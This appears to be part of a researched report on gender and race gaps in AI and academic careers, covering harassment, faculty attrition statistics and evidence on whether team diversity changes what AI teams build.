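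Women make up a smaller share of new US hires into AI roles than of all US professionals with AI skills. The two figures may describe different people, because someone can have AI skills without holding an AI role. If they did cover the same jobs, women's share of the workforce would be falling unless men were leaving at a higher rate than women. Comparing AI hiring with hiring for other jobs, where women were half of new US hires, is more informative.

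Figures on senior posts are scarcer. The Persistent, a news site, reports on a 2026 LinkedIn analysis that found women's share was about 15 percentage points lower in top executive posts than in more junior ones. It was nearly 10 points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, and about 5 points lower at AI companies than at other firms. These gaps remained after LinkedIn accounted for country, type of role and other factors. The gap in executive posts is not specific to AI, though, and none of the three figures measures women's share of senior AI researchers.

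Race is even harder to measure. The AI Index (2021) included a chapter on diversity, but its team struggled with "the sparsity of publicly available demographic data". Among US residents who earned AI doctorates in 2019, 45 percent were white, 22.4 percent Asian, 3.2 percent Hispanic and 2.4 percent Black. The rest belonged to other groups or had no recorded ethnicity. Black people make up about 13 percent of the US population. Comparable figures for the AI workforce from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

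### Students and trainees

Much of the gender gap exists before anyone applies for a research job. Babeş-Vroman and Nguyen (2020), in *Gender Diversity in Computer Science at a Large Research University*, report that women make up 25 to 30 percent of students in most US computer science departments. They combined three sets of records covering thousands of Rutgers students over five and a half years. The gender gap grew sharply right after the first course for computer science majors, partly because many of the women who took it had never intended to major in the subject. Those women were not leaving a computing career, though the course was a chance to interest them in one.

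Harassment may also affect which students stay. About three quarters of the undergraduate women in the physics conference survey reported it, and Lauren Aycock and colleagues found that certain kinds of harassment were associated with a weaker sense of belonging in physics and a stronger feeling of being an impostor. Both could plausibly lead a student to leave, but the researchers surveyed the students only once and do not know who later left physics.

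Clancy, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Survey of Academic Field Experiences (SAFE)*, asked 666 field scientists, mostly anthropologists and archaeologists, about their time at research sites. Seventy percent of the women and 40 percent of the men had experienced inappropriate or sexual remarks, and 26 percent of the women and 6 percent of the men had experienced unwanted sexual contact. Of the women who had experienced remarks, 84 percent were students or postdoctoral researchers at the time, and 2 percent were faculty. Women's harassers were most often senior to them, while men's were mostly peers.

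The share of trainees among the targets depends partly on who answered the survey. More than half of the respondents were still trainees and could not yet have been harassed as faculty, while every professor had once been a trainee. The survey therefore doesn't show how the risk per year changes over a career. It also spread through social media and personal contacts, and Clancy and colleagues warn that it can't show how common harassment is. The difference between women's and men's harassers is more convincing, because who chose to respond is less likely to explain it.

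Some women stay in universities but not in the tenure-track jobs that most studies count. *Leak or link?* looked at people with STEM doctorates, typically two to five years after graduation. Equal shares of women and men had tenure-track jobs, but 20 percent of women and 13 percent of men had academic jobs outside the tenure track. More of the men worked outside universities, 54 percent compared with 47 percent of the women.

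### Professors

In 40 interviews that RTI International conducted for the National Academies, women described giving up leadership roles to avoid a harasser, moving to another institution, and leaving their field. Statistics on people leaving academia do not count those who give up a leadership role or change institutions, so these figures miss part of the harm.

*Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues, 2023) provides the most comprehensive figures, using employment records for 245,270 tenured and tenure-track professors at 391 US institutions from 2011 to 2020. Women assistant professors were 6 percent more likely than men to leave in any given year, and women full professors were 19 percent more likely, according to CU Boulder's *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023). These differences are relative, so if 4 in 100 male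 full professors left each year, 19 percent more would be about 4.8 in 100 women.

The averages cover every subject and describe AI poorly. Women assistant professors were no more likely to leave than men in any area of STEM. The gap was widest for full professors outside STEM at less prestigious universities. The gap may also be narrowing. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which tracked when scientists in 38 countries stopped publishing, found that gender made less difference for those who began in 2010 than for those who began in 2000.

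Computer science shows only a small gap between the rates at which women and men leave. Morgan, Way and Clauset (2018), in *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field*, compared the staff lists of 205 North American departments in 2011 and 2017. They estimated that 13.7 percent of the women and 12.4 percent of the men had left, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Among assistant professors, a slightly higher share of women than men had stayed.

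*Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* simulated what would have happened between 2011 and 2020 if women and men at the same career stage had left at the same rate. Across all fields, US universities would have had 1,378 more women professors. In computer science, women's share would have been only about 0.55 percentage points higher (about 17.7 percent instead of 17.1), or roughly 28 more women among 5,176 professors. The margin of error for the computer science difference includes zero.

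Hiring changed women's share of professors more than departures did in about 90 percent of fields, including computer science. In mathematics and computing together, women's share of new professors rose by only about 0.25 percentage points a year, an increase that was not statistically significant, compared with 0.91 points across academia.

Some women may leave before they come up for tenure, so tenure decisions alone can understate how many women leave. *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties* covers STEM professors at one university from 1998 to 2012. It found that the university denied tenure to none of the women in the data, but that women resigned voluntarily at higher rates than men, both before and after tenure.

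### How often climate is the reason

Women and men can leave at equal rates for different reasons. In the 2023 study, Spoon and colleagues also surveyed about 10,000 current and former professors. Women, including those in STEM, were more likely than men to feel pushed out of a job and less likely to feel drawn to a better one. The most common reasons women gave concerned workplace climate, which includes poor leadership and a feeling of not belonging as well as harassment and discrimination. Men and women were about equally likely to leave for better work-life balance.

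A new analysis of the survey, *Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* (Spoon, Mendy and colleagues, 2026), covers 6,615 written answers about what needed to be different. Two researchers independently sorted each answer into topics, one of which was devaluation, meaning that someone felt excluded, disrespected, mistreated or held to different standards. Of those who had left academia, 48 percent of women and 22 percent of men described devaluation.

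Among professors still in their jobs, 38 percent of women and 16 percent of men did so. Women of colour mentioned it most often (48 percent), followed by white women (36 percent), men of colour (24 percent) and white men (14 percent). The gap between women and men was 18 percentage points in computer science and 39 in engineering. The size of the gap was unrelated to the share of women in a field, so hiring more women may not be enough to close it.

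Devaluation covers far more than sexual harassment, ranging from not being invited to dinner with a visiting speaker to physical violence, so the 48 percent is not the share of women whom harassers drove out. The survey took place in autumn 2021, during the pandemic, and only 14 percent of the people contacted answered it. A third of those who answered left the comment box blank.

Spoon and colleagues then checked who left in the next two years. Of the 42 women who did, 45 percent had described feeling devalued beforehand, compared with 14 percent of the 97 men. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring about the accuracy of the explanations people give after leaving. But 38 percent of all the women had described feeling devalued, so the women who left were only slightly more likely to have done so, and with 42 people the difference could easily be chance. The follow-up confirms that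 women feel devalued more often than men, but it doesn't show that feeling devalued predicts which women will leave.

### Does harassment make people change jobs?

Most studies of harassment and work measure both at the same time. *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* summarises research linking sexual harassment to lower commitment to an employer and withdrawal from work. Such a link is hard to interpret, because someone who already dislikes her job may remember or report more mistreatment.

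In a 2017 study, the sociologists Heather McLaughlin, Christopher Uggen and Amy Blackstone used data from a project that had followed people from St. Paul, Minnesota, since their early teens. About 80 percent of the women who reported unwanted touching, or a combination of other harassing behaviours, at work around age 30 changed jobs in the next two years, compared with about half of other women.

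After the researchers accounted for other reasons for changing jobs, such as the birth of a child, women who had been harassed were 6.5 times as likely to move as women who had not. That figure must refer to odds, since 6.5 times a 50% rate would exceed 100%. In interviews, some women described leaving for lower-paid work where they expected better treatment.

This is stronger evidence of causation than a single survey, because the women reported the harassment before the period in which the researchers counted job changes, so a later decision to leave could not have influenced their answers. The researchers could also account for each woman's earlier circumstances, but they could not rule out that badly run workplaces both allow harassment and drive people away for other reasons. The women were also not scientists, and half of the comparison group changed jobs within two years, far more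 than among professors. The study makes it likely that serious harassment also causes some departures from AI research, but its percentages can't be applied there.

### AI teams in companies

For AI teams in companies, there are interviews but no reliable departure rates. In a 2022 study cited by Abdulsalam and colleagues, Jeffrey Brown and colleagues interviewed 43 people about why workers from underrepresented groups leave AI teams. The interviewees were workers from minoritised groups, managers of AI teams and people who led diversity work in technology. The interviews suggested that team and company culture was one reason for leaving, whereas most discussion had focused on the supply of graduates.

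The study interviewed managers as well as workers, which gives a second view of the same problem. But it had no comparison group of white men who left similar teams, so it can't show that minoritised workers leave more often, or how many of them leave because of their treatment. The affinity groups' survey can't show this either, because it asked about thoughts of leaving, not departures. A company could calculate departure rates by team, gender, race and seniority from its personnel records.

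### How a small difference adds up over 15 years

About 2 to 5 percent of professors leave each year in the first 20 years after their doctorate, according to WIA Report's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Faculty Attrition Rates* (2023). If a field hired 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 4 percent of the remaining men left each year, about 542 men would remain after 15 years (1,000 × 0.96¹⁵). The table compares this with the number of women who would remain if they were 6 or 19 percent more likely than men to leave each year.

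| Group | Leave each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 4.00% | 815 | 665 | 542 |
| Women, 6% more likely to leave | 4.24% | 805 | 648 | 522 |
| Women, 19% more likely to leave | 4.76% | 784 | 614 | 481 |

Here "left" means remaining in the field. With the larger gap, 61 fewer women in every 1,000 remain, although the yearly rates differ by less than one percentage point. That gap is too large for most careers, because the 19 percent figure applies to full professors, and few people spend their first 15 years at that rank.

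These gaps reduce women's share only slightly. If 200 of 1,000 people hired were women, the larger gap would leave 96 women and 434 men after 15 years, reducing women's share from 20 to 18 percent. The smaller gap would reduce it to 19.4 percent. Departures on this scale matter to the people who leave, but they can't turn an evenly balanced field into one with five men for every woman.

In computer science, the figures from Morgan and colleagues work out to about 2.4 percent of women and 2.2 percent of men leaving each year. At those rates, 69 of every 100 women and 72 of every 100 men would remain after 15 years, though the difference between women and men may not be real.

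In medical schools, the gap in retention between women and men grew over time. *Race, Gender, and Faculty Retention in Academic Medicine* found that the share of women still employed was 1.5 percentage points below that of men after 3 years, 3.8 points after 10 and 4.7 points after 25. The gap can be much larger at individual universities. *Retention and promotion of women and underrepresented minority faculty* found that half of the women hired in science and engineering left within 11 years at one university and within 19 years at another. Most of the men at both universities stayed past the end of the period studied.

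### Other explanations for the low numbers

Choice of degree probably explains more of the shortage of women in AI than departures do, since women are already a minority in computing classes. In robotics, women's share of first authors is about the same as their share of last authors. But some women may choose another degree because they hear that a department treats women badly, and studies of people leaving AI would not include them.

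Pay can explain why professors move to AI companies, which often offer far more than universities. It does not by itself explain why fewer women stay in AI, because the higher salaries are available to both sexes. It would explain this if companies made more offers to men, which would fit the finding that men more often leave for something better. Pay was also among the main complaints in the affinity groups' survey, so some people may leave because they are unhappy with their pay, as well as because another job attracts them.

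Care duties have a clearer effect early in a career. *Leaving Academia* examined couples in which at least one partner wanted an academic career, and found that many people gave up their own academic career to support their partner's or to put family first. This was more common in some fields, including STEM. In the 2026 analysis, professors mentioned care duties less often than almost any other topic, though women mentioned them more than men did. These results are compatible because a survey of professors leaves out people whose family responsibilities kept them from becoming professors.

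Immigration rules and political pressure affect many AI researchers, but their effect on the gender balance is uncertain. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 US universities. Men outnumbered women most among associate professors, by 3.47 to 1. The paper suggests that tensions between the United States and China may have pushed out more women than men at that rank. A count at one point in time can't show who left, and the imbalance may reflect whom universities hired years earlier.

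Visas can also keep people in jobs they would like to leave. Someone on the usual US visa for skilled workers generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer after a job ends. A foreign engineer may put up with a hostile team for longer than an American colleague would. A low departure rate on a team with visa holders is therefore weak evidence that the team treats people well.

Prestige also affects university hiring. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) modelled the careers of 2,659 professors across the 205 departments that award computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada. The prestige of a candidate's university and the candidate's publications best predicted where people found jobs, and adding gender did not significantly improve the predictions. Many hiring experiments also found no bias against women whose applications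 were identical to men's. But women and men differed in their publications and postdoctoral training, so gender could still affect hiring indirectly. For example, a student who leaves a leading lab to escape a harasser may lose a year of publications and a famous supervisor's reference, so a hiring committee that judges every application by the same standard would still rank her lower.

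## Whether the make-up of a team changes what it builds

When a researcher leaves a group because of how colleagues treat her, the group loses the work she would have done there. Many people who study AI argue that this loss affects everyone who uses the technology. In their view, a hostile climate changes who stays in a group, which changes the questions the group asks and the faults it notices, and so the systems it builds.

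The evidence on who stays is mixed. Women feel pushed out of university jobs more often than men do, but in computer science women and men leave at about the same rate. Whether who stays affects what gets built depends on other evidence about how people choose topics, test products, write programs and work in teams.

### The argument in *Discriminating Systems*

The best-known statement of the argument is *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), published by the AI Now Institute at New York University. Whittaker had helped organise the Google walkout five months earlier. Based on a year-long review of existing research, the report concludes that discrimination in the workforce and bias in AI systems are "two versions of the same problem". It argues that each reinforces the other and that nobody can solve one without solving the other.

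Their main example is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which Reuters uncovered in 2018. The software learned from the company's past preferences how to rank job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made it treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure it had no other bias against women, and the company abandoned it.

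This is an example of a feedback loop, since past hiring had shaped a tool that would have shaped future hiring. But the bias came from the company's records, not from something its engineers overlooked, so an all-female team would probably have got the same first result from them.

West and colleagues also list complaints about pay, harassment and promotion at large technology companies, alongside faults in products that such companies sell. The two could share a cause in wider society without one leading to the other. Testing this would require comparing the products of companies that treat their staff well with those of companies that treat them badly, which the report does not do.

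West and colleagues discuss errors in existing products, but they also argue that some systems should not exist, such as software that claims to detect a person's sexuality from a photograph. Making such software more accurate for every group would not answer their objection, which is about what people choose to build.

### Who asks which questions

The strongest evidence that researchers' identity affects what they work on comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They used software to sort 441,504 patents by whether they focused on women, men or neither, according to The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*. Patents from all-female teams were 35 percent more likely to focus on women's health than those from all-male teams.

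The difference held across decades and research areas, so the number of women working in fields such as gynaecology does not fully explain it. McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women were also more likely to test whether an invention affected the sexes differently, for example whether a drug had worse side effects in women. People hope a diverse AI team would do something similar.

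In an earlier analysis, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found that when women's share of inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. This happened only where women led the teams, not where more women held supporting roles. An AI lab that hires women as junior researchers while men choose the projects should therefore not expect its research to change much.

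These studies can't show that being a woman causes an interest in women's health, because people choose their own projects. The cause hardly matters for estimating what a field loses when women leave, since it loses their projects either way. It matters much more to a manager who adds a woman to a team with a fixed project and expects new ideas.

In 2022 Diego Kozlowski and colleagues studied race and gender together in a very large set of papers by US authors, inferring both from names. Authors tended to work on topics connected with their own group. Topics with more minority authors received fewer citations, and those authors were also cited less than others on the same topic. Researchers who need citations to get a job therefore have a reason to avoid subjects they might otherwise have brought into the field.

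The evidence for AI itself is thinner. In 2019 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, compared British AI papers that had at least one woman author with papers that had none, inferring gender from authors' names. The comparison covered machine learning and the social aspects of computing in 2012 and 2015. The Conversation's *AI is in danger of becoming too male* explains that it used word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. The two groups differed significantly, and papers with a woman author tended to be more applied and more concerned with social questions, including fairness and health.

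The number of authors could explain part of this difference. If 12 percent of authors are women, about 23 percent of two-author papers would have at least one woman, compared with about 54 percent of six-author papers. Any difference between large and small projects would look like a difference between papers with and without women. Women may also have joined projects whose subject was already settled. The result fits the patent studies, but it doesn't show that women changed what their teams studied.

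### Who notices faults: *Gender Shades*

In a well-known case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, both Black women, exposed a fault in commercial face-analysis products. Buolamwini was then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Buolamwini has described how a program could not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2 percent of another. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the first, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95 percent on it.

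Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a new collection of official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their people's skin ranges from very dark to very light. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new collection.

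The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong. The last column comes from a second test in August 2018.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

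The photographs were easy ones, with even lighting and people facing the camera, so everyday pictures would probably have produced more errors.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies released new versions within seven months. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and their systems misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured the error rates of Amazon and Kairos before. The speed of the changes also suggests that the three companies could have fixed much of the problem earlier if they had looked for it.

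The case supports the idea that people notice faults that affect them. But other researchers had already found similar problems. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition systems used by US police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Their test was new because they examined skin type and gender together and named the companies.

The case also doesn't show that the companies needed different engineers. They improved their products after an outside test, and nothing suggests that they changed their teams first. A good audit can partly replace a diverse team if someone thinks to test the right groups.

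A larger test shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a team's make-up from the effect of its training data. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face recognition algorithms, which match faces to identities. Many wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. Their developers may have been quicker to notice errors on Asian faces, but they probably also had more Asian faces to train on.

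IBM said in 2020 that it would no longer offer general-purpose face analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire features that guess a person's gender or age. The error rates from 2018 are therefore a poor guide to products on sale in 2026.

### Accounts from inside AI teams

More recently, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, questioned 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. On a project that translated sign language automatically, one participant said that having a deaf colleague had "completely changed the way we worked", and another said it had made the team rethink how people would interact with the system. On another project, the team added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to its data because standard models did not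 represent them.

These examples show how a colleague's experience can lead to a specific design decision, which statistics on patents or papers can't show. But in each example, the colleague's knowledge was directly relevant to the product. A deaf colleague who uses sign language is an expert on what a sign language translator must do, but she wouldn't necessarily notice faults in an unrelated system.

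de Souza Santos and colleagues did not test the finished products or compare them with the work of less diverse teams. No participant reported conflict caused by diversity, although other research has found it, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have given answers they thought were socially acceptable. The description of the interviews is also inconsistent. At least 22 interviews of 23 minutes or more would take over eight hours, but the paper reports less than five hours of recordings.

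### The experiment on biased programmers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the best direct test of whether programmers' characteristics affect their software. In this field experiment, about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics test scores from biographical details. They then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

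The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group received biased training data, in which some kinds of people were missing.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting for missing people.

The biased data over-represented people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics, according to *Biased Programmers or Biased Data*, an abstract of the same study. The researchers also tested whether the programs made different predictions for pairs of invented people who differed only in gender.

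Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it and wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

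Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. This result counts against the idea that hiring different programmers would by itself make software fairer. However, only about 5 percent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between their programs and everyone else's.

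The experiment did find that averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results, because their mistakes were less alike. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes. Suppose each program's errors have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The average of two programs' predictions then has an error variance of (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.6 the variance is 0.8, and with a correlation of 0.2 it is 0.6.

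Averaging the two programs' predictions makes them more accurate but not necessarily fairer. If both programs underestimate women by five points, their average does too. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, is wrong, since the article itself reports that individual programmers were about equally biased whatever their race or gender.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, point out that the engineers in the experiment worked alone, so they could not question each other's assumptions. They also note that the experimenters had already chosen what to predict and how to measure success, and had disguised the names of the biographical details. An engineer therefore had few chances to use what she knew about the people in the data.

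Those earlier choices can matter a great deal. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A colleague who knew about this difference in access might have objected before anyone wrote the program. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because nobody in it had the chance to object at that stage.

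### Do mixed teams do better work?

Research on teams in general gives two reasons a mixed team might do better. Its members may know different things, or they may share what they know more fully. In a group of similar people, members often assume everyone has the same information, so they leave things out. They are also more reluctant to disagree. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite experiments in which socially mixed groups reached better answers than uniform ones, even though their members felt less comfortable and less certain.

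Studies of scientific papers often find an advantage for mixed-gender teams too. In ecology, a 2013 study by Lesley Campbell and colleagues found that papers by mixed-gender teams received 34 percent more citations than papers by single-gender teams. Yang Yang and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among 6.6 million medical papers, those by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more often highly cited than those by single-gender teams of similar size. The advantage remained after they accounted for differences between individual researchers.

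That adjustment accounts for the possibility that better scientists join mixed teams, but not that the same scientist forms a mixed team for her more ambitious projects. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and a highly cited AI paper can describe a biased system.

Results from ordinary workplaces are less encouraging, with meta-analyses finding overall effects of social diversity on performance that range from slightly negative to positive. The effect tends to be better when the task is complex or creative, members have similar amounts of power, and leaders support people from underrepresented groups. A hostile climate removes some of these conditions, and people who fear retaliation are less likely to point out problems, so harassment can affect a team's work even if nobody leaves.

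Speaking up helps only if colleagues listen. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite Hofstra and colleagues' analysis of three decades of US doctoral dissertations. The analysis found that students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce novel work, but that other researchers discounted this work and it was less likely to lead to an academic job.

Another objection is that the argument for diversity treats people as representatives of their group. A Black engineer may have no interest in testing face recognition, and a white colleague may have studied its errors for years. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga agree that insight takes active engagement with the issues and does not come automatically from belonging to a group. They also object to making people justify their presence by improving a company's results. Fair treatment at work needs no such justification. The findings on information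 sharing partly answer the objection, because everyone in the mixed groups contributed more, not only the person from the minority.

### Data, money and management

A rival view is that a system's behaviour depends mainly on its training data and on what managers and funders want, and only slightly on who its engineers are. The programmer experiment and Amazon's recruiting tool support the claim about data. Google's order to withdraw the paper on language models and the Alan Turing Institute's shift towards defence show managers and funders overruling researchers, regardless of who was on their teams.

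The rival view is probably right about engineers who receive a fixed task and a fixed dataset. But people also choose the data and goals, deciding which photographs to collect, whether to measure need by cost, and whether a product is ready for release. The patent research suggests that the gender of the people who make these decisions matters, which is a reason to look at who leads AI teams as well as how many women are on them.

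*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI coding tools generated 800 websites. The tools used demographic information about the developer that was irrelevant to the task. Two developers who ask for the same website may therefore get different ones because of a tool's assumptions about them, even if neither contributes any ideas. A difference between two teams' products would then be weak evidence that the teams had thought differently.

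### The missing evidence on finished systems

Only the last link, from the make-up of a team to the behaviour of the AI systems it releases, has no direct evidence. No study seems to have compared released systems built by teams that differed in make-up but had similar data, budgets and goals. Nor has anyone followed teams with a hostile climate as members left and those who remained finished a product.

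Robotics has the same gap. *Gender and Robots* (Widder, 2022) reviewed 46 studies of social robots and found that people tend to see robots as male by default and apply human gender stereotypes to them. The studies compared robots or their users, not the robots' designers.

The patent figures give a rough idea of how large the effect of departures might be. In the earlier example of a field that hires 20 percent women, the larger gap in departure rates reduced women's share to 18 percent after 15 years. If AI research responded as biomedical patents did, that 2-point fall would reduce the share of projects focused on women by about 0.24 percentage points, or 24 projects in every 10,000. Raising women's share from 20 to 50 percent would add about 3.6 points, or 360 projects in every 10,000. Both figures assume that women would lead teams as often as they did in the patent data, and the second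 also applies the estimate to a very large change in women's share.

On these assumptions, the general shortage of women affects what researchers work on far more than the difference in departures does. The effect of harassment could still be larger than the first figure if it keeps women from entering the field, becoming leaders or speaking up.

A company could test part of the link between a team's make-up and what it builds without waiting 15 years. It could randomly assign reviewers to mixed or uniform groups, give every group the same unreleased system, and count the serious faults each group found and the number that managers then fixed.
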